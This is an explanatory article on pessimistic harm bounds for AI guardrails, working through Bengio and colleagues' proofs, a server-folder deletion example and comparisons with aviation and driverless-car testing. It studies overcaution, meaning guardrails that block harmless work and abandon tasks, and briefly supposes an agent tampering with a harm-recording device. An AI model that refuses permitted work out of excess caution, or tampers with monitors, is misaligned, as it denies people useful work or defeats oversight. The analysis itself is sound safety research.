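# The usefulness cost of pessimistic harm bounds for AI systems

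## What is a pessimistic harm bound, and what does it cost in usefulness?

A pessimistic harm bound is a deliberately high estimate of the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm. A program calculates this probability under each explanation of the world that the evidence leaves plausible, then keeps the highest figure. If that figure exceeds a fixed limit, the action does not go ahead. The method comes from theoretical AI safety research, and much of the recent work on it is by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. It can stop an action whose danger a best estimate would understate, but it also stops harmless actions, and their benefits are lost.

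### Hypotheses, weights and harm

Each of these explanations is a hypothesis (some authors say "theory"), a complete probabilistic account of how observations and harm arise. It assigns a probability to anything the system might see next, given what has happened so far. "This folder is obsolete" is too small a claim to be a hypothesis, though a hypothesis might imply it. Researchers usually assume that one hypothesis on the list generates the data. They call it the true hypothesis and write it i*. The system does not know which one it is.

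Every hypothesis starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data come in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for an AI that makes predictions and pursues no goals, gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight, which falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down. Once data come in, the posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability of the data under it. For example, suppose three hypotheses have prior weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the data are 15 times as probable under the first as under the third, and 4 times as probable under the second as under the third. The products are in the ratio 9 to 0.8 to 0.2, so the posterior weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

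*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm as a yes-or-no event, with H = 1 if harm occurs and H = 0 if it does not. The paper leaves open what counts as harm. Any ambiguity in the definition becomes part of the uncertainty over hypotheses, so two hypotheses can agree about what an action will do and still differ on whether the result is harmful. The yes-or-no form is convenient, but it ignores severity, so a dented bumper and a fatal crash count the same if the definition covers both. A sensible limit on the probability of harm therefore depends on how bad the defined event is.

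A guardrail permits or rejects each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The harm threshold, C, is the highest estimated probability of harm at which the guardrail permits an action. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, describes plans to use its predictor as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

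Simpler guardrails already exist. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail is an AI model that receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. *CORA* (2026), which deals with agents that operate mobile apps, also lets the user set a limit on the average rate of harmful executed actions, say 1 percent, and uses held-out examples to calibrate a cut-off that keeps the rate within that limit. This guarantee applies to the average over many actions and depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples. A pessimistic harm bound is harder to satisfy because it applies to each action, including actions unlike any that came before.

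The idea is one of a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. Such a system has a world model, which describes how its outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Here the weighted hypotheses are the world model, the event H is the specification, and the verifier compares the estimated risk with C.

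In practice a system can only approximate the posterior weights, because calculating them exactly requires summing over an enormous number of possible causes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but inferring rain from wet grass means weighing snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else that might have wetted it. A neural network can estimate the answer, but the error in its estimate calls for some additional caution.

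### The committee and its most worried member

Bengio and colleagues explain the case for pessimism by imagining a committee of wise members whose theories all fit the available data equally well. Exactly one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities is in effect a vote, which works when the member with the correct theory sides with the majority. But if that member alone expects harm, the others outvote them and the committee approves the action.

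The committee can protect itself by using its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm. Since one of the members is right, the true probability cannot be higher than that estimate.

Real hypotheses differ in credibility, however, and a system that let even the least credible ones block any action would never do anything. The bound therefore uses only the plausible set, meaning the hypotheses with enough posterior weight to pass a plausibility cut-off, α. A smaller α admits more hypotheses. Leaving some out brings back a small risk of excluding the true one, so the formal guarantee holds only with a probability that the designer accepts in advance.

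A guardrail can use either of two rules. The averaging rule rejects an action if its average harm probability across hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is above a threshold C. The worst-case rule rejects an action if its harm probability is above C under at least one hypothesis in the plausible set.

### One action under three hypotheses

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Harm means permanently losing data that somebody needs, and the threshold C is 0.01. Three hypotheses remain, with the posterior weights worked out above. The first is that the folder is just old backups, the second is that a forgotten program occasionally reads from it, and the third is that it may well hold the only copy of records still in use.

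| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: obsolete backups | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00090 |
| Second: occasional use | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.00064 |
| Third: possibly the only copy | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00600 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0075, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the averaging rule permits the deletion. The worst-case rule blocks it because the highest harm probability in the table is 0.30, thirty times the threshold.

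Whether blocking the action is a good decision depends on which hypothesis is true. If the first is true, the risk was one in a thousand, a tenth of what the threshold allows, and the guardrail has blocked useful housekeeping unnecessarily. If the third is true, the guardrail has blocked an action that had a three-in-ten chance of destroying the records and that the averaging rule would have allowed.

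Averaging takes account of unlikely but dangerous hypotheses. A system that trusted only its best hypothesis would put the risk at 0.001. The average is more than seven times that, and four fifths of it comes from a hypothesis with a weight of only 0.02. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends averaging because ordinary training methods can leave a neural network committed to one explanation when several fit the data equally well, whereas averaging still counts the others. Over many decisions, and with correct weights, averaging also strikes a reasonable balance between harm and usefulness. Suppose losing the records would be a hundred times as bad as the deletion is good. Permitting the deletion then gains 0.9 of its value if the first hypothesis is true, and loses 29 times its value if the third is. Weighted by the posterior across all three hypotheses, the net gain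 is about a quarter of the deletion's value, yet the worst-case rule would forbid it.

The argument for blocking the deletion is that the calculation may be wrong and that some losses happen only once. Posterior weights depend on prior weights, which the designer chooses. If the designer had started with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same data would have left the third hypothesis with a weight of about 0.056 and raised the average harm probability to about 0.018, and the averaging rule would also have blocked the deletion. The worst-case rule blocks it under either prior, as long as the third hypothesis stays in the plausible set. But the worst-case rule is sensitive to the cut-off for that set. With a cut-off of 0.05, the third hypothesis drops out under the original weights, the highest remaining harm probability is 0.008, and the deletion goes ahead.

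### What a false block costs

A false block is the rejection of an action whose true harm probability is below C, regardless of how the action would have turned out. If the third hypothesis is true, seven in ten deletions would turn out fine, but blocking them is not a false block because the 30 percent risk of harm is above C. The deletion is within the limit under the first and second hypotheses, so if the posterior weights are right, there is a 98 percent chance that the block in the example is false. The guardrail cannot determine whether a block is false when it makes the decision.

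A false block comes from an alarmist hypothesis, one that fits the data but wrongly assigns a high probability of harm to a harmless action. More data do not always rule it out, because a hypothesis can match the truth on everything observed so far and differ only on what would happen if the agent did something it has never done. A guardrail that forbids the action also prevents the observation that would show whether the hypothesis is right. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories of this kind may be consistent with even an arbitrarily large dataset. The first open problem they list is whether anyone can bound how much avoiding harm hampers the agent. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, written for a wider readership, Bengio asks whether a system can avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

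The usefulness cost is the value lost through false blocks and the deferrals and abandoned tasks that result from them. It takes three forms, which differ considerably in size.

Usefulness falls least when the guardrail blocks a single useful action. For example, if an agent cannot delete a folder, it can compress the folder instead, and the company still gets most of the disk space it wanted. The loss is the difference in value between the action the guardrail rejected and the best one it allowed. Some guardrails make it easier for the agent to find an alternative. The one in *OSGuard* returns a short explanation with each rejection, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state.

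Usefulness is lost in a second way when the agent hands the decision to a human. The deletion may still happen, but the agent has to wait while an administrator looks into it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built this option into a forerunner of the worst-case rule. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until these cover a fixed share of the posterior, for instance 95 percent, and then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It also has a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can act for it. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's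 performance eventually at least approaches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. These are long-run results, and whoever employs the mentor must pay for the help the agent needs before then.

Usefulness falls most when the agent has to abandon a whole task. In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, an episode ends as soon as the guardrail rejects every available action, and the agent loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps. On the servers, the agent may have been clearing space for a software upgrade. If the guardrail rejects every way of clearing it, the company loses the upgrade, which was worth far more than the disk space alone. Long tasks are especially likely to be abandoned. An agent that needs a hundred steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false block that it cannot work around, will finish only about 37 percent of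 the time.

Stopping can also cause harm, since a disk that nobody clears eventually fills up and may crash the server. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define a guardrail that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above what it would be if the system abstained. They assume that withholding the answer is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. They write that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries risk, and that a guardrail that judges actions needs a conservative default to fall back on. Doing nothing may not be a conservative default for an agent halfway through an upgrade, with some services already switched off.

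## Why does the guarantee make the system overestimate harm?

The worst-case rule guarantees that the system's estimate of harm will very probably be at least as high as the true harm probability. Bengio and colleagues obtain this guarantee by proving that the plausible set very probably contains the true hypothesis, and then taking the highest harm probability in the set. When the true hypothesis is in the set, the other hypotheses can only raise the estimate above the true probability.

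The proofs assume that the system computes posterior weights exactly and gives the true hypothesis a prior weight above zero. If the system leaves out the true hypothesis, the weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the posterior repeatedly swings from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

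### Independent data

In the easiest case, every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"), and each hypothesis on the list predicts a different distribution. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, its weight stays larger than that of any other hypothesis.

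To estimate the harm of an action, the system multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the harm probability under that hypothesis. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that after N observations this estimate is never below the true harm probability. If the system picks the true hypothesis, the estimate is exactly right. If it picks another, that hypothesis has a smaller weight than the true one but a product at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

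In the backup folder example, these products are the contributions to the average. The only-copy hypothesis contributes the most, 0.006 compared with 0.0009 for the obsolete-backups hypothesis, so the estimate is 0.30. If the folder is obsolete, this estimate is 300 times too high.

More data would eventually correct this. The obsolete-backups hypothesis will determine the estimate once the only-copy hypothesis has less than 1/300 as much weight, and the ratio is now 1/45. But the safer the action, the longer the correction takes. If the true harm probability were one in a million, the ratio would have to fall below 1/300,000. If it were exactly zero, the overestimate might never go away, because the true hypothesis's product would also be zero, and any hypothesis that predicts some harm and still has some weight would have a larger product.

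The result has two other weaknesses. First, nobody knows when N has passed, and before then the estimate can be too low. Suppose the only-copy hypothesis is true but its weight has fallen to 0.002 after early data. Its product is then only 0.0006, so the system uses the obsolete-backups hypothesis instead and estimates the risk at one in a thousand when it is really 30 percent. Second, an agent's data are not independent draws, because what it sees depends on its earlier actions, and it changes its behavior as it learns.

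### How far the true hypothesis can fall

Without independence, the true hypothesis may never come to dominate, but Bengio and colleagues can still prove that it is unlikely to lose much of its initial weight.

Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true hypothesis. W starts at 1/P(i*) and rises whenever the evidence is misleading. W is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its present value.

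To see why, let q(z) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the next observation being z. Let m(z) be the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it, weighted by their posterior weights. When z occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by q(z)/m(z), and so multiplies W by m(z)/q(z). Since the true hypothesis generates the data, z occurs with probability q(z). The expected new value of W is therefore

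Σ q(z) × W × m(z)/q(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W,

where the sum runs over the observations that can actually occur. The q(z) terms cancel, and the m(z) terms add up to at most 1.

Suppose the true hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and under its only rival, the chance of heads is 90 percent. Each has a weight of 0.5, so W is 2. Heads would lower the true hypothesis's weight to about 0.36 and raise W to 2.8. Tails would raise the weight to about 0.83 and lower W to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average value of W after the flip is still 2.

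The next step uses Ville's inequality. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as the basis of most, if not all, methods for building confidence sequences, which are running ranges that should contain an unknown quantity at every moment. Under the inequality, a supermartingale that starts above zero and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating W as the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. An investor could buy at the start and sell if the price rose tenfold. If the price did so more than a tenth of the time, the investor would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption.

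Since W starts at 1/P(i*), the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ × P(i*)) is at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ × P(i*) (Proposition 4.2).

In the folder example, the weight on the only-copy hypothesis has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that misleading data would ever cut its weight tenfold was at most one in ten. That is unlikely, but not so unlikely that a careful designer would ignore it.

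Ville's inequality uses a single δ to limit the probability that the bound ever fails, however many actions a guardrail checks. Markov's inequality, a more elementary result, gives the same limit only for one moment chosen in advance, so a guardrail that used it to check thousands of actions would have to add up thousands of failure probabilities.

This step can't be tightened much either. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. The true hypothesis gives that observation probability δ, while the rival treats it as certain. The observation therefore occurs with probability δ. When it does, if the true hypothesis had a small prior weight, its posterior weight drops to roughly δ times the prior weight and stays there.

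### A bound that can exceed 1

The simplest way to turn this floor into a limit on harm is to divide by it. The true harm probability equals the true hypothesis's product (weight times harm) divided by its weight. The product is no larger than the largest product on the list, and the weight is very probably at least δ × P(i*). So, with probability at least 1−δ, the true harm probability is at most

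(largest product) / (δ × P(i*)).

This is Proposition 4.3, which Bengio and colleagues call the weak bound. In the example, the largest product is 0.006. The designer does not know which hypothesis is true, so the safe choice for P(i*) is the smallest prior weight on the list, 0.2. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.006/(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.30. With δ = 0.01, it is 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

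The formula overestimates harm because it combines the current weights with a lower limit on the true hypothesis's weight, and the actual weight may never come near that limit. More data does not fix this. Even if the true hypothesis had gained all the weight, the bound would still be 1/(δ × P(i*)) times the true harm probability. With δ = 0.1 and P(i*) = 0.2, the bound would be 50 times the true probability. The deletion, with a true risk of 0.001, would get a bound of 0.05, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block it.

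Bengio's earlier *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed rejecting an action if the product of weight and harm exceeds a threshold under any hypothesis. A threshold of 0.01 would permit the deletion, since the largest product is 0.006. But at δ = 0.1, the weak bound would then guarantee only that the true harm probability is below 0.01/0.02, or 50 percent. Lowering that to 1 percent would require a threshold of 0.0002, and the obsolete-backups hypothesis alone would then block the deletion.

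### The plausible set

The stronger result avoids dividing by anything. The system ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, from highest to lowest, and admits the hypothesis in position n to the plausible set if

(weight of number n) ≥ α × (total weight of numbers 1 to n).

The top hypothesis always qualifies. When α is between 0 and 1, the set is finite even if the list is infinite, because each new member raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1−α) and the total cannot exceed 1.

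In the example the running totals are 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00. The occasional-use hypothesis has about 8 percent of the total at its position, and the only-copy hypothesis has 2 percent. The choice of α therefore decides whether the deletion goes ahead:

| α | Plausible set | Highest harm probability | Decision at C = 0.01 | Prior weight the true hypothesis needs if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Obsolete backups, occasional use | 0.008 | Permit | Above 0.5 |
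| 0.01 | All three | 0.30 | Block | Above 0.1 |

The last column comes from the condition in Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 that α be smaller than δ × P(i*). Under this condition, with probability at least 1−δ, the true hypothesis's weight always stays at or above δ × P(i*), and so above α. The running total is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is admitted to the plausible set. The true hypothesis is therefore always in the set (Proposition 4.4), and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5). The same 1−δ probability covers every action the agent might propose, at every step of the run.

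In the α = 0.05 row, with δ = 0.1, the guarantee applies only if the true hypothesis had a prior weight above one half. Only the obsolete-backups hypothesis did, with 0.6. The theorem therefore supports the permission to delete only if the folder is obsolete, when deleting it was safe anyway. If the only-copy hypothesis is true, its prior weight of 0.2 means that the guarantee applies only for failure probabilities above 25 percent. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee applies whichever of the three hypotheses is true.

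Proposition 4.4 is a variant of a theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) about a system that learns to copy a human demonstrator. That system ranks its models of the demonstrator in the same way and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model. They acknowledge that the designer has to estimate that weight and that they have no general guidance for doing so. The problem is worse with many hypotheses, since the true one may have only a tiny share of the prior.

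A method from statistics avoids having to guess P(i*), the prior weight of the true hypothesis. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) covers problems such as estimating how many balls in an urn are green while drawing them one at a time, but one of its methods works wherever a posterior can be computed. This method keeps every hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than δ times its own prior weight. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the resulting set contains the true hypothesis at all times is at least 1−δ. With δ = 0.05, the cut-offs for the three hypotheses in the example are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, so all three stay and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

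However, this set also admits many more alarmist hypotheses. If an alarmist hypothesis has predicted every observation exactly as the true hypothesis did, Bayes' rule has multiplied both weights by the same factor. The alarmist hypothesis then stays in the set as long as the true one does, even if its prior weight was one in a billion. A fixed α of 0.01 would normally have excluded it.

### Nothing limits the error on the high side

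The proof of Proposition 4.5 uses only the fact that the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, so it still holds if every other hypothesis in the set greatly overestimates harm. A guardrail that put the harm probability of every action at 1 would satisfy the inequality and block everything. In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, the guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was near 0.

The same argument also gives a lower limit on the true harm probability, which is the lowest estimate in the plausible set. With α = 0.01, the true risk of the deletion very probably lies between 0.001 and 0.30. The system can therefore infer that its estimate is very probably no more than 300 times too high, but it can't tell whether the estimate is too high at all. The range narrows only if the plausible hypotheses' estimates for this particular action move closer together.

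The plausible hypotheses come to agree about things the system keeps observing. For a system that predicts a sequence, Cohen and colleagues compare the true probability of each possible next observation with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. They prove that the expected sum of the squared gaps over an unlimited run is at most (24/P(i*) + 12)/α³. If the system observes at every step whether harm has occurred, this bound also limits overestimates of harm, because overestimating the chance of harm is the same as underestimating the chance of no harm.

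This is only slightly reassuring. With α = 0.01 and P(i*) = 0.2, the limit is 132 million, which allows well over a billion overestimates of 0.3 each. That is a worst case, and actual performance may be far better. The more serious problem is that the result covers only predictions the system later checks, and the system never checks its predictions about actions the guardrail blocks.

Bengio deliberately guards against one kind of error more than the other. He writes that wrongly treating an implausible hypothesis as plausible would not be too worrisome, since it would only make the system "more conservative than we should" be. He wants to avoid missing a hypothesis that would have predicted a catastrophe. That priority is reasonable when the possible harm is human extinction, but less convincing for an agent that tidies servers, where a false block is by far the more common mistake.

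### The open problem of overcaution

Bengio and colleagues list "upper-bounding overcautiousness" as their first open problem. It is hard because some simple hypotheses that overestimate harm may remain consistent with the data however much is collected. If the prior also favors simplicity, these hypotheses start with enough weight to stay above the cut-off.

Bayes' rule changes the ratio between two hypotheses' weights only when they give different probabilities to something the system observes. Suppose the folder is obsolete, and the list includes a twin of the obsolete-backups hypothesis with a fiftieth of its prior weight. The twin makes the same predictions about every log entry and file access, but it puts the probability of harm from deleting the folder at 0.30. The ratio stays at one to fifty however many logs the system reads. Even when all the other hypotheses have negligible weight,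 the twin still has a weight of about 0.02. With α = 0.01, it never leaves the plausible set, so the guardrail never permits the deletion.

The independent-data result avoids this problem only by assuming that no two hypotheses predict the same observations, which excludes twins. Averaging also avoids it in this case, because the average harm probability settles at about 0.007, below the threshold. In their later work on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues base the guardrail on the predictor's own estimate, which approximates the posterior average, rather than on the most alarming plausible hypothesis. But an average can fall below the true harm probability, so that design lacks the protection of Proposition 4.5.

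Removing every hypothesis that predicts harm without support in the data can also remove useful warnings. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which the system learns about harm from a recording device. Under one hypothesis, H = 1 means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that the device has recorded harm. While the device works, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights does not change. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set. If tampering with the device is also harmful under the hypothesis about actual harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt at tampering, before there is any evidence of what tampering does. The system cannot use the data to tell this useful warning from the twin's false alarm about the folder.

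Telling the twin from the original requires information from another source. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. For example, an administrator who deleted the folder would produce the one observation on which the twin and the original differ.

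## How does the cost grow as the permitted risk shrinks?

A few harmless deletions are enough to rule out a hypothesis that assigns a high probability of harm. Suppose the administrator deletes other folders of the same kind, and the twin hypothesis assigns a 0.30 probability of harm each time. Each harmless deletion multiplies the twin's odds relative to the true hypothesis by 0.7. Two of them reduce the odds from 1 in 50 to just below 1 in 100, so with α = 0.01 the twin drops out of the plausible set. A hypothesis that puts the risk at 0.011 also blocks the deletion when the harm threshold C is 0.01, but it stays in the set far longer because each harmless deletion multiplies its odds by only 0.989. As C falls, hypotheses that assign smaller risks can block an action, and these take the most evidence to rule out.

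### How many harmless trials clear an action

Take an alarmist hypothesis that agrees with the true hypothesis about everything except one action. The true hypothesis gives the action no chance of harm, while the alarmist hypothesis gives it a probability p. If the action goes ahead n times without harm, that record had a probability of 1 under the true hypothesis and (1−p)^n under the alarmist one. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the alarmist hypothesis's odds by (1−p)^n. If the two started with equal odds, the alarmist hypothesis leaves the plausible set once (1−p)^n falls below about α. For small p, that takes about

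n = ln(1/α) / p

trials, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Hypotheses with a large p disappear quickly, and the last one able to block the action has a p only just above C. Clearing the action therefore takes about ln(1/α)/C trials. With α = 0.0001, ln(1/α) is 9.2, so the guardrail needs about 920 harmless trials at C = 0.01, 92,000 at C = 0.0001 and 9.2 million at C = 0.000001. The choice of α matters much less, since making α a hundred times smaller raises the number of trials by only half.

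Statisticians use a similar formula, the "rule of three". If an event has not happened in n independent trials, 3/n is an upper 95 percent confidence bound on its probability. The 3 is approximately ln(1/0.05), because an event with probability 3/n would be absent from all n trials only about 5 percent of the time. By this rule, 300 trials without the event support a limit of 1 percent. The worst-case rule with α = 0.0001 needs about three times as many trials for the same limit.

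Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and equally risky, and that any harm shows up at once. The guardrail's figure also depends on the equal starting odds. If experience with similar actions justified starting the alarmist hypothesis at odds of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials at C = 0.01 would fall from 920 to 230. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using such knowledge. They conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative," and warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when they feed into later decisions. A guardrail uses its harm bound to make such decisions.

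The formula also assumes that the action is completely harmless, which few actions are. Bengio and colleagues give a more general result for independent data. Each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis over a rival by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ. With C = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, blocking an action whose true risk is 0.001 or 0.005 would be a false block. Preventing it would take roughly 1,400 trials at the lower risk and about 6,000 at the higher one, and around 30 of those 6,000 trials would do harm.

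### Why the limits become so small

A limit of 1 percent per action can allow a much higher total risk over many actions. Bengio and colleagues' simulated agent takes up to 25 steps, and they note that a 0.1 probability of harm at every step would make harm about 93 percent likely by the end. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.0004 per step, and an action would need about 23,000 harmless trials before it was permitted.

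An agent that works for years might take a million actions. A lifetime risk of 1 percent, divided equally, allows each action a risk of one in a hundred million. With α = 0.0001, clearing one kind of action then takes about 920 million harmless trials, or 920 times as many actions as the agent will ever take. A shorter life does not change this ratio, because the limit per action rises as the number of actions falls. The evidence would therefore have to come from many copies of the agent or from outside sources.

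Dividing the risk equally is stricter than necessary, since some actions, such as reading a log file, carry almost no risk. If only 10,000 of the million actions could plausibly do harm, the designer could allow each of them a one-in-a-million risk and would need 9.2 million trials. But the designer would have to know in advance which actions those were.

Engineers have divided risk in this way for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. The software processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in all, so the permitted failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

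A widely used language model would need a limit of similar size. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. If a company accepted a 1 percent chance of one such event a year, and its model answered a billion queries a day, the limit per query would be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

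AI companies rarely publish a number that could serve as C. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues contrast them with older industries. US aviation limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A common threshold is "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that this phrase lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

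Anterola and colleagues try to supply numbers by multiplying, for each route to harm, the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They give illustrative figures for cyberattacks but find the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any defensible limit. A guardrail designer would therefore have to choose C with little guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin on risk thresholds, to allow for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that people get around. A tenfold margin on C would require ten times as much evidence.

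### What testing for rare failures has achieved

The best-known comparison is with driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this at 95 percent confidence, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Under the worst-case rule with α = 0.0001, they would have to drive about 845 million miles.

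| Limit | Harmless trials by the rule of three | Harmless trials with α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable: 10⁻⁶ per plant-year | 3 million plant-years | 9.2 million plant-years |
| US drivers' death rate: 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles | 845 million miles |
| 1 percent over a million actions: 10⁻⁸ per action | 300 million actions | 920 million actions |
| US aviation: 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | 3 billion flight-hours | 9.2 billion flight-hours |
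| Butler and Finelli's flight software: 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ inputs | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ inputs |

These figures are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites estimates of 5 billion to 30 billion miles from RAND, Volvo and Mobileye. These estimates differ in how large an improvement over human drivers the test has to show.

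Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's minimum. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had. Measuring more common harms takes much less data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that covered only about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. So a guardrail could have good evidence about minor crashes long before it had enough to rule out deaths at the same standard.

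The figures are worse for software. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of their flight program that just met the target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Hardware engineers can avoid such tests by combining parts that fail independently. Three parts that each fail one time in a thousand will all fail at once one time in a billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming this independence for separately written versions of a program. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest".

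Language models are easier to test because a tester can ask the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

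They also found a way to measure such risks with 10 to 20 times fewer sampled answers than ordinary sampling needs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered version, and then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This works because the researchers can calculate an answer's probability under both versions of the model. A guardrail's designer cannot calculate such probabilities for a company's servers, where the harm depends on who still needs the files.

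Another approach is to extrapolate from a set of test queries to the much larger number expected in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time, but their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low 34 percent of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a company deciding what to fix, but a pessimistic bound should almost never be too low.

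### Blocking an action prevents the test

All these calculations assume that the trials take place. Under the worst-case rule they may never start, because a blocked action produces no trial, and without trials the alarmist hypothesis stays as probable as before. For example, Waymo's cars could not have driven their first mile if a guardrail had first required 845 million harmless miles from those same cars.

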